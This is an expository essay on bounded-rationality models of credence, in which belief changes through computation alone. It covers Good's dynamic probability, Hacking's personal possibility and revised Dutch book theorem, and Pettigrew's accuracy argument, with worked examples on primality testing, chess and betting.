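# Credence as the result of computation: models of belief that changes with thinking time

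## Why the standard model gives thinking no effect on belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 (certainty that the statement is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences change when people learn something about the world. Checking the forecast, for example, might raise that credence to 0.95. Credences can also change through thinking alone. A student who suspects that a theorem is false, but finds a proof after an hour's work, will have a much higher credence in it without having made any new observations.

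Bayesian epistemology studies how strong beliefs ought to be. Its standard model specifies exactly how evidence should change a credence, but doesn't allow for a change that comes from thinking alone. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed models that do, in which a credence is the result of a limited calculation and so depends on how far the calculation has run. These models share some parts of the standard model but not others.

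### The rules for credences

Most Bayesians accept two core norms, which Hanti Lin sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Both apply to a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. The first, Probabilism, governs credences at a single time. It requires the credences in the possibilities to be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in a statement to equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. These are the axioms of probability in their finite form, and credences that obey them are coherent.

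Conditionalization is the norm for change. On learning E, and nothing more, a person sets to 0 her credence in every possibility where E is false, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Her new credence in a hypothesis H is then her old credence in H given E:

Cr_new(H) = Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is above 0.

Suppose she gives 0.3 to rain with dark clouds in the morning, 0.1 to rain without them, 0.2 to a dry day with dark clouds and 0.4 to a dry day without. Her credence in rain is 0.4. When she looks out and sees dark clouds, the two possibilities without them drop to 0, the other two double, and her credence in rain rises to 0.6.

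The best-known argument for these norms is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed for probabilism. Its premise is that a person with credence 0.75 in a statement will pay up to $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true. In Lin's example, someone has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, which sum to more than 1. She pays $75 for a bet on A and $30 for a bet on not-A, then collects $100 whichever is true, so she always loses $5. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The conclusion is that credences which expose a person to one are defective. Critics reply that a person who hates gambling may refuse good bets without being any less confident, and that losing money is a practical fault, not obviously a fault in belief.

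Coherence is about how credences fit with each other, while calibration and the Brier score measure how well they fit the facts. A person is well calibrated if their credences match frequencies, so that 70% of the statements to which they give 0.7 are true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between credences and outcomes, with a true statement coded as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 in rain gives a score of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and still have different Brier scores. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. One who announces 1 on every rainy day and 0 on every dry day is also perfectly calibrated but has a score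 of 0.

### Why the axioms require logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is certainty of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what one knows. Probabilism implies it. Each possibility in the model is a consistent description of how things might be, so a logical truth is true in all of them and a contradiction in none. By the axioms, the credence in a statement is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true, and the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1. A logical truth therefore gets credence 1 and a contradiction gets 0. If A entails B, then B is true in every possibility where A is true, so the credence in B cannot be lower than the credence in A. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, treat these two results as the main sources of logical omniscience, and stress that both hold however hard it may be to see that a statement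 is a tautology or that one statement entails another.

The usual account of what people believe already includes the same demand. On that account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes as the received view, the object of a belief is a proposition, which is a set of possible worlds. If arithmetic holds in every possible world, then "2 + 2 = 4" and "999,983 is prime" are both true in every world, so they express the same proposition and nobody can have two different credences in it. Some philosophers prefer to treat sentences as the objects of belief, since different sentences can be true in the same worlds. That helps only if the model also lets a person take different attitudes to equivalent sentences, which most of the standard models forbid.

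The statistician Leonard Savage did much to build the modern theory of subjective probability. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), he imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that any such allowance would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

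The definition of pi settles which of the ten statements "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9" is true. If the digit is 3, for example, then "the digit is 3" is true in every possibility, so the standard model requires credence 1 in it and credence 0 in the other nine. Nearly anyone without a computer would give one tenth to each. Those credences are incoherent under the model even though they sum to 1, because they give a total of nine tenths to statements that are true in no possibility.

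The betting argument leads to the same conclusion. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology assumes that people will sell bets at the price their credence sets as readily as they buy them. It defines a Dutch book as a combination of wagers that can be shown, by deductive logic alone, to entail a sure loss. A person with credence one tenth in each possible digit will sell, for $10, a promise to pay $100 if the digit is 3. The definition of pi entails that the digit is 3, so she is certain to lose $90. This is a much less convincing charge of irrationality than the earlier one, because the buyer has to do the computation that the seller had no time for in order to find the flaw, whereas anybody can find the flaw in 0.75 and 0.30 by adding them.

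Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a less extreme example than remote digits of pi, in which the reader is offered £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simpler facts of arithmetic that she is already highly confident of, so by the rules of probability she should be confident of the answer too. Schwarz also uses the example of chess. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one player has a strategy that guarantees a win or both can force a draw. So before the first move, two ideal Bayesian players who cared only about winning would agree to a draw, or one would resign. Schwarz remarks that agents who fit the model "have no need to calculate anything".

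Conditionalizing on the result of a calculation doesn't change a coherent person's credences either. The result is a logical truth T, in which she already has credence 1. If she conditionalizes on T, her credence in any hypothesis H becomes Cr(H and T) / Cr(T), which equals Cr(H) / 1, so it stays the same. Skipper and Bjerring conclude that the orthodox model allows for empirical learning but not logical learning, because nobody can learn what she already knows.

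This result is plainly wrong in the case of Albert Einstein's work on the orbit of Mercury. In 1915 he tested his new theory of general relativity against an anomaly in the orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. His derivations showed that his theory entailed the anomalous figure, while Newton's did not, and he became more confident in general relativity without making any new observation. Lin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following John Earman, presents the episode as a dilemma for conditionalization. If the norm applies only when new evidence arrives, it lets people change their credences at whim in between. If it also requires credences to stay the same when there is no new evidence, it implies that Einstein was wrong to become more confident.

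Many Bayesians regard probabilism as an ideal for how credences ought to fit together, and hold that human shortcomings do not refute an ideal. This is reasonable, but Savage's bettor still doesn't know what to stake before she has computed the digit. Others defend the idealization by its uses in statistics, where a scientist runs a program that simulates an ideal reasoner to keep human limits out of her inference, though the program also has to stop at some point. A more modest repair is to weaken the axioms. De Finetti's version lets a person have no credence at all in some statements, and requires only that any credence she has in a logical truth be 1. That excuses people who have never considered the digit, but a person who has to name a price has considered it. A still weaker version permits a range in place of a number, as long as the range for a logical truth includes 1. The bettor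 does not know which of the ten statements about the digit is true, so the only range that is safe for all of them is 0 to 1, which does not determine a price.

### Credence as the result of computation

I. J. Good's dynamic probability and Ian Hacking's proposal to treat calculation as learning facts were two early answers to Savage's problem. Both drop the assumption that a reasoner has already drawn every conclusion. Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, presents the same idea in the forum post *More Narrow Models of Credences*. He finds it bizarre that the classical agent comes with credences already computed for all possible statements, and suggests that a credence is the result of an "[arbitrarily large]" amount of computation by "a reasonable inference engine". The post is a sketch, and Gooen says he has not looked far into earlier work.

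Gooen argues, in part, that a list of credences in all possible statements would be uncountably infinite, so no amount of computation could hold it. Whether the list would be uncountable depends on what counts as a statement, since a finite alphabet allows only countably many finite sentences, while sets of possible worlds can be uncountable. But even a finite list can be too large to store in practice. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions. Without simplifying assumptions, its designer must store a probability for each of the 2^50 combinations of true and false propositions, which is more than a quadrillion numbers. Gooen proposes computing credences on demand, and he would like credences to be specified so that they vary with computation or effort.

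His definition doesn't give anyone a credence until three things are specified. One is the procedure, because "reasonable inference engine" doesn't pick out a particular algorithm, and two sensible algorithms can return different credences after the same amount of computation.

Another is the budget, the amount of computation the reasoner may use before it must report, measured in steps, samples, seconds or some other unit. The bracketed phrase in Gooen's wording is important here because, with an unlimited budget, any procedure that works will find the digit of pi, and the credence will be 0 or 1, as the axioms require. The credence can be one tenth, or vary with effort, only if the budget is finite.

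The last is the target, the value that the calculation is meant to approach. For a digit of pi, the target is the true digit. Thinking cannot reveal today whether it will rain tomorrow, so the sensible target for rain is the ideal posterior, the credence that unlimited computation would produce from the same evidence and the same prior (the credences held before the evidence came in). If the ideal posterior is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.5 after a minute's thought is 0.2 away from it, and this gap is separate from her uncertainty about the weather.

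### An example: is 999,983 prime?

The claim that 999,983 is prime, which is true, illustrates how such a credence changes. The procedure is trial division by the primes in order, the budget is a number of divisions, and the target is the truth.

If the reasoner has noticed only the size of 999,983, a natural first credence that it is prime is about 0.072. This comes from the prime number theorem, which implies that the proportion of primes among the whole numbers near a large number n is about 1/ln(n), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 999,983 this is 1/13.8.

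She then tests 2. Half of all whole numbers are even, and no even number near a million is prime, so primes are twice as dense among the odd numbers as among all whole numbers. Since 999,983 is odd, she divides her credence of 0.072 by 1/2 and gets 0.145, using unrounded figures. A third of the odd numbers are multiples of 3, and none of those near a million are prime. The digits of 999,983 add up to 47, which is not a multiple of 3, so she divides her credence by 2/3 and gets 0.217. The last digit also rules out 5, so she divides by 4/5 and gets 0.271. Finally, dividing 999,983 by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, so she divides her credence by 6/7 and gets 0.317.

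| Divisors tried | Share of numbers near a million with none of them as a divisor | Credence that 999,983 is prime | Credence of an omniscient reasoner | Average Brier score of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.072 | 1 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.145 | 1 | 0.062 |
| 2, 3 | 1/3 | 0.217 | 1 | 0.057 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 4/15 | 0.271 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 8/35 | 0.317 | 1 | 0.049 |

The last column gives the reasoner's Brier score if she treats every number near a million the same way and reports 0 as soon as she finds a divisor. She is well calibrated at each budget; for example, about 31.7% of the numbers that survive all four divisions are prime. Extra divisions improve her Brier score because they let her tell more of the composite numbers from the primes. The omniscient reasoner scores 0 in every row. Enough further divisions would raise the credence that 999,983 is prime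 to 1, but they belong under the topic of best estimates within a computation limit.

At each step she divides an old credence by the probability of what she has found, which has the form of conditionalization. But "999,983 is odd" is a truth of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner gives it credence 1 from the start, and conditionalizing on it changes nothing. The credence changes here only because this reasoner treats 999,983 as an arbitrary number near a million until she has done the division.

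Since she does treat it that way, we can ask whether her credences move as they would in response to evidence. One test is the martingale property, which requires her expected later credence to equal her present credence. Conditionalization guarantees this whenever a person is about to learn which of several exclusive and exhaustive statements E1, E2, ... is true. Her expected later credence in H is the sum of Cr(Ei) × Cr(H | Ei). Each term equals Cr(H and Ei), and the terms add up to Cr(H). The condition rules out foreseeable drift. Someone who expects an hour's thought to raise her credence on average has no good reason to wait the hour before raising it.

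In the example, the reasoner who is about to try dividing by 2 regards odd and even as equally likely. If the number is even, her credence falls to 0, and if it is odd, her credence doubles to 0.145. The expected value is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.145, which is 0.072, her current credence. The credences in the table keep rising because 999,983 passes every test, but she could not have known beforehand that it would.

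However, the martingale property is a weak condition. The omniscient reasoner satisfies it by staying at 1, and so does a reasoner who never divides and stays at 0.072. It also does not distinguish between procedures. If the reasoner had started by dividing by 7, her credence would have fallen to 0 with probability 1/7 and risen to 0.084 with probability 6/7, so its expected value would still have been 0.072. The Brier score does distinguish between the two first steps, since its average falls only to 0.066 after a single division by 7 but to 0.062 after a single division by 2.

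## Good's dynamic probability

The British statistician I. J. Good called a probability that can change through calculation or thought alone a dynamic probability. He wanted a theory of probability that mathematicians and chess players could use, since much of their work is drawing consequences from what they already know. A mathematician may think a conjecture more likely after checking a few cases on paper, and a chess player may become less confident in an attack after looking two moves further ahead. Good set out the theory in *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977).

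### The changed axiom

Good writes P(E | H) for the probability of E given H. In the standard theory, this is 1 whenever H implies E. Good derived this rule as a theorem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), provided that H does not have probability 0. In the 1977 paper, he treats it as an axiom and weakens it, so that P(E | H) must be 1 only when we have seen that H implies E. He also attaches a time to every probability.

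Suppose a remote digit of pi is 3, and Savage's bettor gives this a probability of 0.1 at noon. She then computes the digit, and by one o'clock her probability is 1. Under the old axiom, her noon value was a mistake. Good thinks the new axiom removes the inconsistency. At noon she hasn't seen the implication, so no rule requires her probability to be 1. The values at noon and at one o'clock don't conflict because they belong to different probability functions.

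She still has to respect the logical relations she has seen. She can see without computation that the digit is exactly one of the ten from 0 to 9, so her ten probabilities must add up to 1. She can give each digit a probability of one tenth, but not one fifth, because ten fifths would add up to 2.

Good had held a version of this view for decades. His *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* (2003) lists an axiom "A4' (for dynamic probability)" and traces it to the 1950 book. In *Corroboration, Explanation, Evolving Probability, Simplicity and a Sharpened Razor* (1968), he called the same idea "evolving probability".

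### Chess positions

Chess is Good's main example, because the rules and the position on the board determine what will happen if both sides play perfectly. A player who has to move within a few minutes cannot work that out. She looks some moves ahead along the lines that seem important, producing a tree of possible continuations. At the end of each branch, she judges White's chance of winning from features she can take in at a glance, such as the pieces left on the board. Good calls these judgments superficial probabilities.

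She then works backwards from the ends of the tree to the current position. On Black's turns, she assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, and on White's turns, she takes the move that is best for White. The number this gives for the current position is its dynamic probability.

Suppose White can move a knight or a pawn, and Black has two replies to each. After the knight move, the superficial probabilities of a White win are 0.70 and 0.40, and after the pawn move they are 0.60 and 0.55. Black would choose the reply with the lower probability, which is 0.40 after the knight move and 0.55 after the pawn move. White therefore prefers the pawn move, and the dynamic probability of the position is 0.55.

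Good derives superficial probabilities from the pieces on the board using weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds. Chess players count material in pawns, with a bishop worth about 3.25. Good conjectures that an advantage in material is proportional to weight of evidence. If an extra pawn triples the odds of winning, an extra bishop multiplies them by 3 to the power 3.25, or about 35.5. Starting from even odds and ignoring draws, an extra pawn gives a probability of winning of 0.75 and an extra bishop gives 0.97. A bishop against three pawns is an advantage of a quarter of a pawn, which gives 0.57.

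Suppose White now looks one move further into the branch valued at 0.40 and discovers that Black's reply there loses a bishop. Multiplying that branch's odds of 2 to 3 by 35.5 gives about 24 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. Black would therefore choose the other reply to the knight move, which gives White 0.70. The knight move is now better than the pawn move, and the dynamic probability of the position rises from 0.55 to 0.70, although nothing has changed on the board.

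The conjecture can only be about players who make mistakes. Between two perfect players the result is already settled, so an extra pawn either decides the game or makes no difference. Anyone with a large collection of ordinary players' games could test the conjecture by counting how often the side with an extra pawn or bishop goes on to win. "White's chance of winning" can mean either the probability that White can force a win or the probability that White will win this game. Whether White can force a win is a matter of pure calculation, so unlimited thinking would bring its probability to 0 or 1, but whether White will win this game also depends on the opponent's mistakes, and no amount of analysis would make that certain.

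### When to stop analysing

A player also needs to know when to stop looking ahead. Counting material in the middle of an exchange of pieces is misleading, because the next capture may reverse the count. Good bases the decision to stop on a position's agitation, which is how much a player should expect its utility to change with one more unit of analysis. It is sensible to stop and make a superficial judgment when agitation is low, and to spend more time when it is high. Good had already discussed agitation in *A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess* (1968).

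In the example above, suppose that before looking further White thought there was a 10% chance of finding that the reply loses a bishop. If she found it, her probability of winning would rise by 0.15, from 0.55 to 0.70. If she did not, she would play the pawn move and still have 0.55. So on average the extra look adds 0.015 to her probability of winning, and it is worth taking if using the time on her clock lowers that probability by less than 0.015.

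Good also claims that dynamic probabilities obey the martingale property, which means that a reasoner can't expect further thought to raise or lower them on average. Whether limited reasoners have to satisfy this condition is disputed, but the chess example shows which probabilities it could apply to. White can satisfy it for the branch she is about to examine, whose current value of 0.40 is the average of a 10% chance of 0.96 and a 90% chance of about 0.34. But the value of the whole position should rise on average from 0.55 to 0.565, because White can change her move if the branch turns out to be better and keep it otherwise. If agitation measured the average change in a branch's value, rises and falls would cancel out and it would be zero everywhere, so it has to measure either the size of the change or the gain from being able to choose a different move.

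### Information from calculation

Good's paper also proposes a measure of knowledge that applies to mathematics. If a statement has dynamic probability p, proving it yields -log p of information. In the standard model a theorem has probability 1, so proving it yields no information. On Good's measure, discovering a digit of pi that had a probability of one tenth yields about 3.3 bits.

The measure also divides the information gained from a calculation among its steps. The reasoner who was testing whether 999,983 is prime started with a credence of 0.072, so a proof at that point would have given her 3.8 bits. After she had ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7, her credence was 0.317, and a proof would have given her only 1.7 bits, because the four divisions had already provided the other 2.1.

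However, -log p is the information she would gain if the number turned out to be prime, and she doesn't know that it will. At the start she thinks it is almost certainly composite, and learning that it is would give her only 0.11 bits. Averaged over the two possible answers, her expected gain is 0.37 bits. After the four divisions she is much less sure, so her expected gain rises to 0.90 bits, even though a proof that the number is prime would now give her less information than before.

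She can't tell from either figure whether the calculation is worth doing. Learning a digit of pi gives her 3.3 bits of information whether she has bet a dollar or her house on it. To weigh the benefit of a calculation against the effort it takes, she has to know how the result might change what she does.

### The theorem on free evidence

A. J. Ayer asked why anybody should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct given its evidence. Good answered in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), by proving that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published an early form of the argument in 1931.

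The proof compares two plans. Under the first, a person chooses now. Her expected utility is that of the best available act:

max over acts a of the sum over states i of Cr(i) × u(a, i),

where u(a, i) is the utility of act a in state i. Under the second plan, she first learns which of several exclusive and exhaustive statements E1, E2, ... is true, and then chooses. Her expected utility is

the sum over k of Cr(Ek) × [max over acts a of the sum over i of Cr(i | Ek) × u(a, i)].

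Let a* be the act that is best now. Under the second plan, she could choose a* whatever she learns. This would have the same expected utility as choosing now, because her credences after learning average out to her present credences. But for each Ek she can instead pick the act that is best given Ek, which is at least as good as a*. The second plan is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever there is some chance that the evidence will make her prefer another act. The proof assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't itself reduce her utility or affect how well the acts turn out, and that she will update by conditionalization.

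In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) credits both Good and Savage with proving the theorem, and uses Richard Jeffrey's updating rule to extend it to uncertain evidence. Under this rule, if a glimpse in poor light raises someone's credence in E to only 0.8, her new credence in H is 0.8 × Cr(H | E) + 0.2 × Cr(H | not E). The extension suits thinking fairly well, because someone who adds up a long column of figures in her head may be only 90% sure of the total.

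Good extends his theorem from evidence to thinking by replacing E1, E2 and so on with the possible results of a calculation. Doing a calculation that uses no resources then never lowers expected utility. The extended theorem requires the thinker to have credences about what the result will be, and to change her other credences to what conditionalizing on the actual result would give.

### Type II rationality

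Thinking usually takes time and effort. Good distinguishes ordinary rationality, which maximizes expected utility, from what he calls type II rationality, which maximizes expected utility with the time and effort of thinking included. Savage had doubted that the theory could account for these without paradox, and Ian Hacking answered him with an example that includes them.

The search for primes gives another example. Someone offers the reasoner a $20 ticket that pays $100 if a certain number near a million is prime. Before deciding, she can divide the number by 2, 3, 5 and so on, at $1 per division, stopping as soon as she finds a divisor. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount. The table shows her prospects if she sets the maximum number of divisions in advance.

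| Largest divisor she will try | Expected gain from the ticket | Expected number of divisions | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | 1.00 | -$1.00 |
| 3 | $0.57 | 1.50 | -$0.93 |
| 5 | $1.90 | 1.83 | $0.07 |
| 7 | $2.67 | 2.10 | $0.57 |
| 19 | $3.82 | 2.91 | $0.91 |
| 23 | $3.97 | 3.08 | $0.89 |

The third column grows slowly because she usually finds a divisor early. The theorem implies that if thinking were free, every extra division would leave her at least as well off. If each division costs $1, she should stop after dividing by 19. Once her credence is high enough for her to buy the ticket, dividing by another prime p has about a 1/p chance of saving her the $20, which is worth a dollar as long as p is below 20.

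The table also shows a weakness of judging analysis one unit at a time, as agitation does. Dividing by 2 can raise her credence to at most 0.145, and she still wouldn't pay $20 for the ticket. Since that division can't change her decision, it is worth nothing by itself. A reasoner who weighed the value of each division separately against its cost would never start, and would miss an expected gain of 91 cents.

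A further difficulty for Type II rationality is that working out when to stop thinking also takes thinking. Calculating this table takes more arithmetic than the eight divisions it recommends. If that effort counts too, the person doing it has to ask whether the table is worth calculating, and then whether that question is worth asking. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, uses the value of information to analyse decisions about whether to think, and discusses how this regress returns when an agent deliberates about its own deliberation. In practice, somebody has to end the regress with a rule that nobody has fully justified, such as a fixed time limit for each move.

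### What the changed axiom leaves open

Good's axiom allows a credence to change when a person sees an implication, but it doesn't determine the new credence. Einstein's derivation of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit from general relativity is an example. Suppose that, leaving Mercury aside, he gave the theory a credence of 0.1. Before the derivation, he gave the anomaly a probability of 0.2 if the theory was true and 0.05 if it was false. Since he knew that the anomaly was real, Bayes' theorem gave him a credence of 0.31 in the theory. Once he saw that the theory implied the anomaly, Good's axiom required him to replace 0.2 with 1. If he kept 0.1 and 0.05 unchanged, his credence in general relativity rose to 0.69.

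But the axiom doesn't require him to keep them fixed. He could have lowered his starting credence from 0.1 to 0.022 at the same moment, and his credence in the theory would have stayed at 0.31. Good's axioms allow this, though it looks like an evasion, because each set of credences obeys all of them at its own time. The martingale property doesn't rule it out either, because someone who planned to stay at 0.31 whatever the derivation showed would expect no change.

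Good might reply that he never claimed his theory determines credences. In the 1950 book, he doesn't claim to give strict rules for choosing a reasonable body of beliefs, and he often allows a probability to be a wide interval. For example, he lets the initial probability that a man has extrasensory perception lie anywhere between 10^-20 and 10^-3. This is a fair defence of leaving initial probabilities vague, but not of leaving their changes vague. In the example, a man with this ability guesses each coin toss correctly with probability 3/4, while anyone else does so with probability 1/2. Each correct guess multiplies the odds that he has the ability by 1.5, and each wrong guess halves them, whatever initial probability in that interval one chose. But seeing an implication determines such a factor only if the reasoner also holds her other probabilities steady.

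The word "seen" causes a separate problem. Suppose someone has seen that H implies F and that F implies E, but has never put the two together. If this counts as having seen that H implies E, then she has also seen the conclusion of every proof whose individual steps she has seen, however long the proof. A reasoner who knew all the basic steps of logic would be close to logical omniscience again. If it doesn't count, Good's axiom allows her to be certain of F given H and of E given F, yet give E a probability of 0.3 given H, even though a moment's thought would correct the mistake.

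Good's chess player avoids most of this because she follows a definite procedure. Her way of counting material, the branches she examines and her rule for working backwards determine one number for each amount of analysis. The axiom specifies none of these, so two programs that value a bishop differently could analyse the same position for ten seconds each and return 0.55 and 0.70 without breaking any of Good's rules.

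## Hacking's proposal to treat calculation as learning facts

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking answered Savage's question about whether a theory of credence could allow for the effort of thinking. Good had weakened an axiom so that a person's credences need to respect only the implications she has seen. Hacking instead rebuilt the axioms around what she knows. On Hacking's account, a bettor who computes a digit of pi learns a fact, just as she does when she looks out of the window and sees dark clouds.

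### The dynamic assumption

A conditional probability, Cr(H | E), describes a person before she knows whether E is true. It gives her price for a bet on H that is void if E is false. Hacking distinguishes this from her credence in H once she knows E. In the weather example, she began with a credence of 0.5 in dark clouds and 0.6 in rain given dark clouds. The probability axioms don't require her credence in rain to be 0.6 after she sees the clouds. If she moves to 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in a dry day, she is coherent both before and after looking out.

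Hacking calls the claim that the two numbers must be equal the dynamic assumption. It amounts to conditionalization, and it needs a separate argument because the usual Dutch book argument covers only bets that a person accepts at a single time. David Lewis later supplied one that uses bets at two times. Suppose she plans to move her credence in rain to 0.9 if she sees clouds, and a bookmaker knows this. Before looking out, she pays him $10 for a bet that returns $20 if there are clouds. She also accepts $60 from him for a promise to pay $100 if it rains, and this bet is void if there are no clouds. If she then sees clouds, she buys a $100 bet on rain from him for $90. The two rain bets together lose her $30 whether or not it rains, and the cloud bet gains her $10, so she loses $20 overall. If there are no clouds, she loses the $10 she paid for the cloud bet.

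The same argument works when E is the result of a calculation, as long as neither the bettor nor the bookmaker knows the result when they make the first bets. The reasoner testing 999,983 followed the dynamic assumption by doubling her credence that the number was prime when she found that it was odd.

The assumption covers only cases where someone comes to know E. If she only becomes more confident of E, Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence fits the case better. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey calls himself a Bayesian, though not by Hacking's definition.

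### Personal possibility and the weakened axioms

A calculation can teach a person something only if she was unsure of the result beforehand. Hacking therefore assigns credences to sentences rather than to sets of possible worlds, so a person can have credence 1 in "2 + 2 = 4" and 0.072 in "999,983 is prime".

Hacking also changes what counts as possible. A statement is personally possible for someone if she does not know it is false. If the remote digit of pi is 3, then "the digit is 4" contradicts the definition of pi, but it stays personally possible for Savage's bettor until she computes the digit. "It is raining" is logically possible whatever the weather, but it stops being personally possible for her when she sees that the sky is clear.

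Hacking places personal possibility on a scale of meanings of "possible", which runs from "not known to be false" up to "logically possible" and beyond. For example, a chess player who says that her move is possibly safe may mean that she knows of no refutation, that a few minutes' thought would not turn one up, or that none follows from the rules and the position. If her opponent has a forced checkmate that would take a minute to find, her claim is true only in the first, weakest sense. Hacking's axioms use personal possibility in place of the logical possibility used in the standard axioms.

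Hacking's proposal changes two axioms. The standard theory requires credence 1 in every logical truth, but Hacking requires it only in what the person knows to be true. The standard theory also requires the credence in "H or I" to equal the credence in H plus the credence in I whenever H and I are logically incompatible. Hacking requires this only when the person knows they are not both true. As under Good's axiom, Savage's bettor may give each digit a credence of one tenth, but her ten credences must still add up to 1.

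Hacking's proposal works only if a person can know P, and know that P implies Q, without yet knowing Q. Otherwise she would automatically know everything that follows from what she knows, and the weakened axioms would be almost as strict as the originals.

### The revised Dutch book theorem

In the standard theory, a person is incoherent if her credences commit her to bets that together entail a loss. For Hacking, she is incoherent only if someone who knows no more than she does could bet against her and be sure of winning.

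Savage's bettor assigns a probability of one tenth to each possible digit, so she will accept $10 for a promise to pay $100 if a given digit is correct. She loses $90 to anyone who buys the promise on the correct digit. But the buyer can be sure of his profit only if he has computed the digit, and then he knows more than she does. Losing to him is no more a sign of irrationality than losing to someone with inside information about a horse race.

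If she instead gives a credence of one fifth to each of the ten digits, she will pay $20 for each of ten bets that return $100 if their digit is right. She pays $200 and collects $100, so she loses $100. Her opponent can be sure of this just by knowing that exactly one digit is right, which she knows too. An equally informed opponent can also exploit her if she gives a credence of 0.9 to a statement she knows is true. He pays her $90 for a promise of $100 if the statement is true, and both of them know that he will collect. Each case breaks one of the two weakened axioms. Under Hacking's revised theorem, a person who breaks these axioms is incoherent in his sense, while one who obeys them is protected from any opponent who knows no more than she does.

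### What a calculation is worth

To deal with the cost of thinking, Hacking describes a bettor who has to compare products of binary numbers. If she bets immediately, each of the simple bets on offer is worth 80 cents to her. If she calculates first, her prospects are worth $2.40 before costs, so calculating adds $1.60. Each step of inference costs 25 cents, so the gain is enough to pay for six steps but not seven.

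These values would arise, for example, if she won $2.40 for a correct bet and lost 80 cents for a wrong one, and thought each product equally likely to be the larger. A bet on either would be worth 0.5 × $2.40 − 0.5 × $0.80, or 80 cents. After calculating, she would be certain to win $2.40. If she started with a credence of 0.9 that the first product was larger, betting on it straight away would be worth $2.08. Calculating would then add only 32 cents, which pays for a single step.

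The standard theory can't reproduce this reasoning, because it makes the bettor certain of the answer from the start. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives a more dramatic case. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a difficult logic problem within seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is obviously reasonable, yet under the standard theory even that slight effort would be wasted. Hacking's axioms allow Watson to be unsure of the answer, which makes looking worth the effort.

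The price of a calculation depends on what counts as a step. Suppose the products are the binary numbers 1011 × 110 and 1101 × 101, which are 66 and 65 in decimal. The bettor can find them with two additions, 101100 + 10110 and 110100 + 1101, and then compare the totals. If a whole addition is one step, she pays 75 cents and the calculation is well worth the price. If each column of digits is a step, she pays at least $3.25 and should bet without calculating. So the example must specify a definite procedure as well as a price.

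### The regress of deciding how much to think

The bettor also has to decide whether to calculate, which leads to the same regress as Good's type II rationality. If she needs two steps to estimate what the answer is worth and how long it will take to find, she has spent 50 cents before she starts the calculation itself, and she might have done better to skip the estimate.

Under Hacking's definitions, the regress doesn't make her incoherent. If she hasn't worked out whether the calculation is worth doing, she doesn't know whether it is, and an opponent who doesn't know either cannot be sure of profiting from her choice. She can bet or start calculating right away without violating an axiom. This lets her act before she has answered every question about how to act, but it gives her no way to decide which question to leave unanswered.

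The stakes limit how many levels of deliberation are worth paying for. If each further level costs at least one 25-cent step, seven levels would cost more than the $1.60 that calculating could add. Someone who faces many similar bets can also work out a rule once, such as "calculate if the answer looks fewer than six steps away", and spread the cost of finding it over all the bets. For a single bet, she has to rely on a habit or a guess.

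### Pettigrew's argument from accuracy

Hacking's theorem is about losing money, and a person may have no interest in betting. Richard Pettigrew extended Hacking's idea to an argument about accuracy. In its usual form, the argument says that credences are irrational if some alternative would be more accurate in every logically possible world. Pettigrew replaces the logically possible worlds with those the person hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or some other means. These can include impossible worlds, such as one where the remote digit of pi is 4.

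Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between credences and truth values. Savage's bettor, with credence one tenth in each digit, has an error of 0.81 for the true digit and 0.01 for each of the other nine, for a total of 0.90. Someone with credence 1 in the digit 3 and 0 in the others has no error if the digit is 3. The digit is 3 in every logically possible world, so the bettor is irrational according to the usual argument. But she has ruled out none of the ten digits, and in the nine worlds where the digit isn't 3, the confident person's error is 2. The bettor's credences are therefore permissible under Pettigrew's version. A credence of one fifth in each digit is still irrational, because its error is 1.00 in all ten worlds, compared with 0.90 for one tenth in each.

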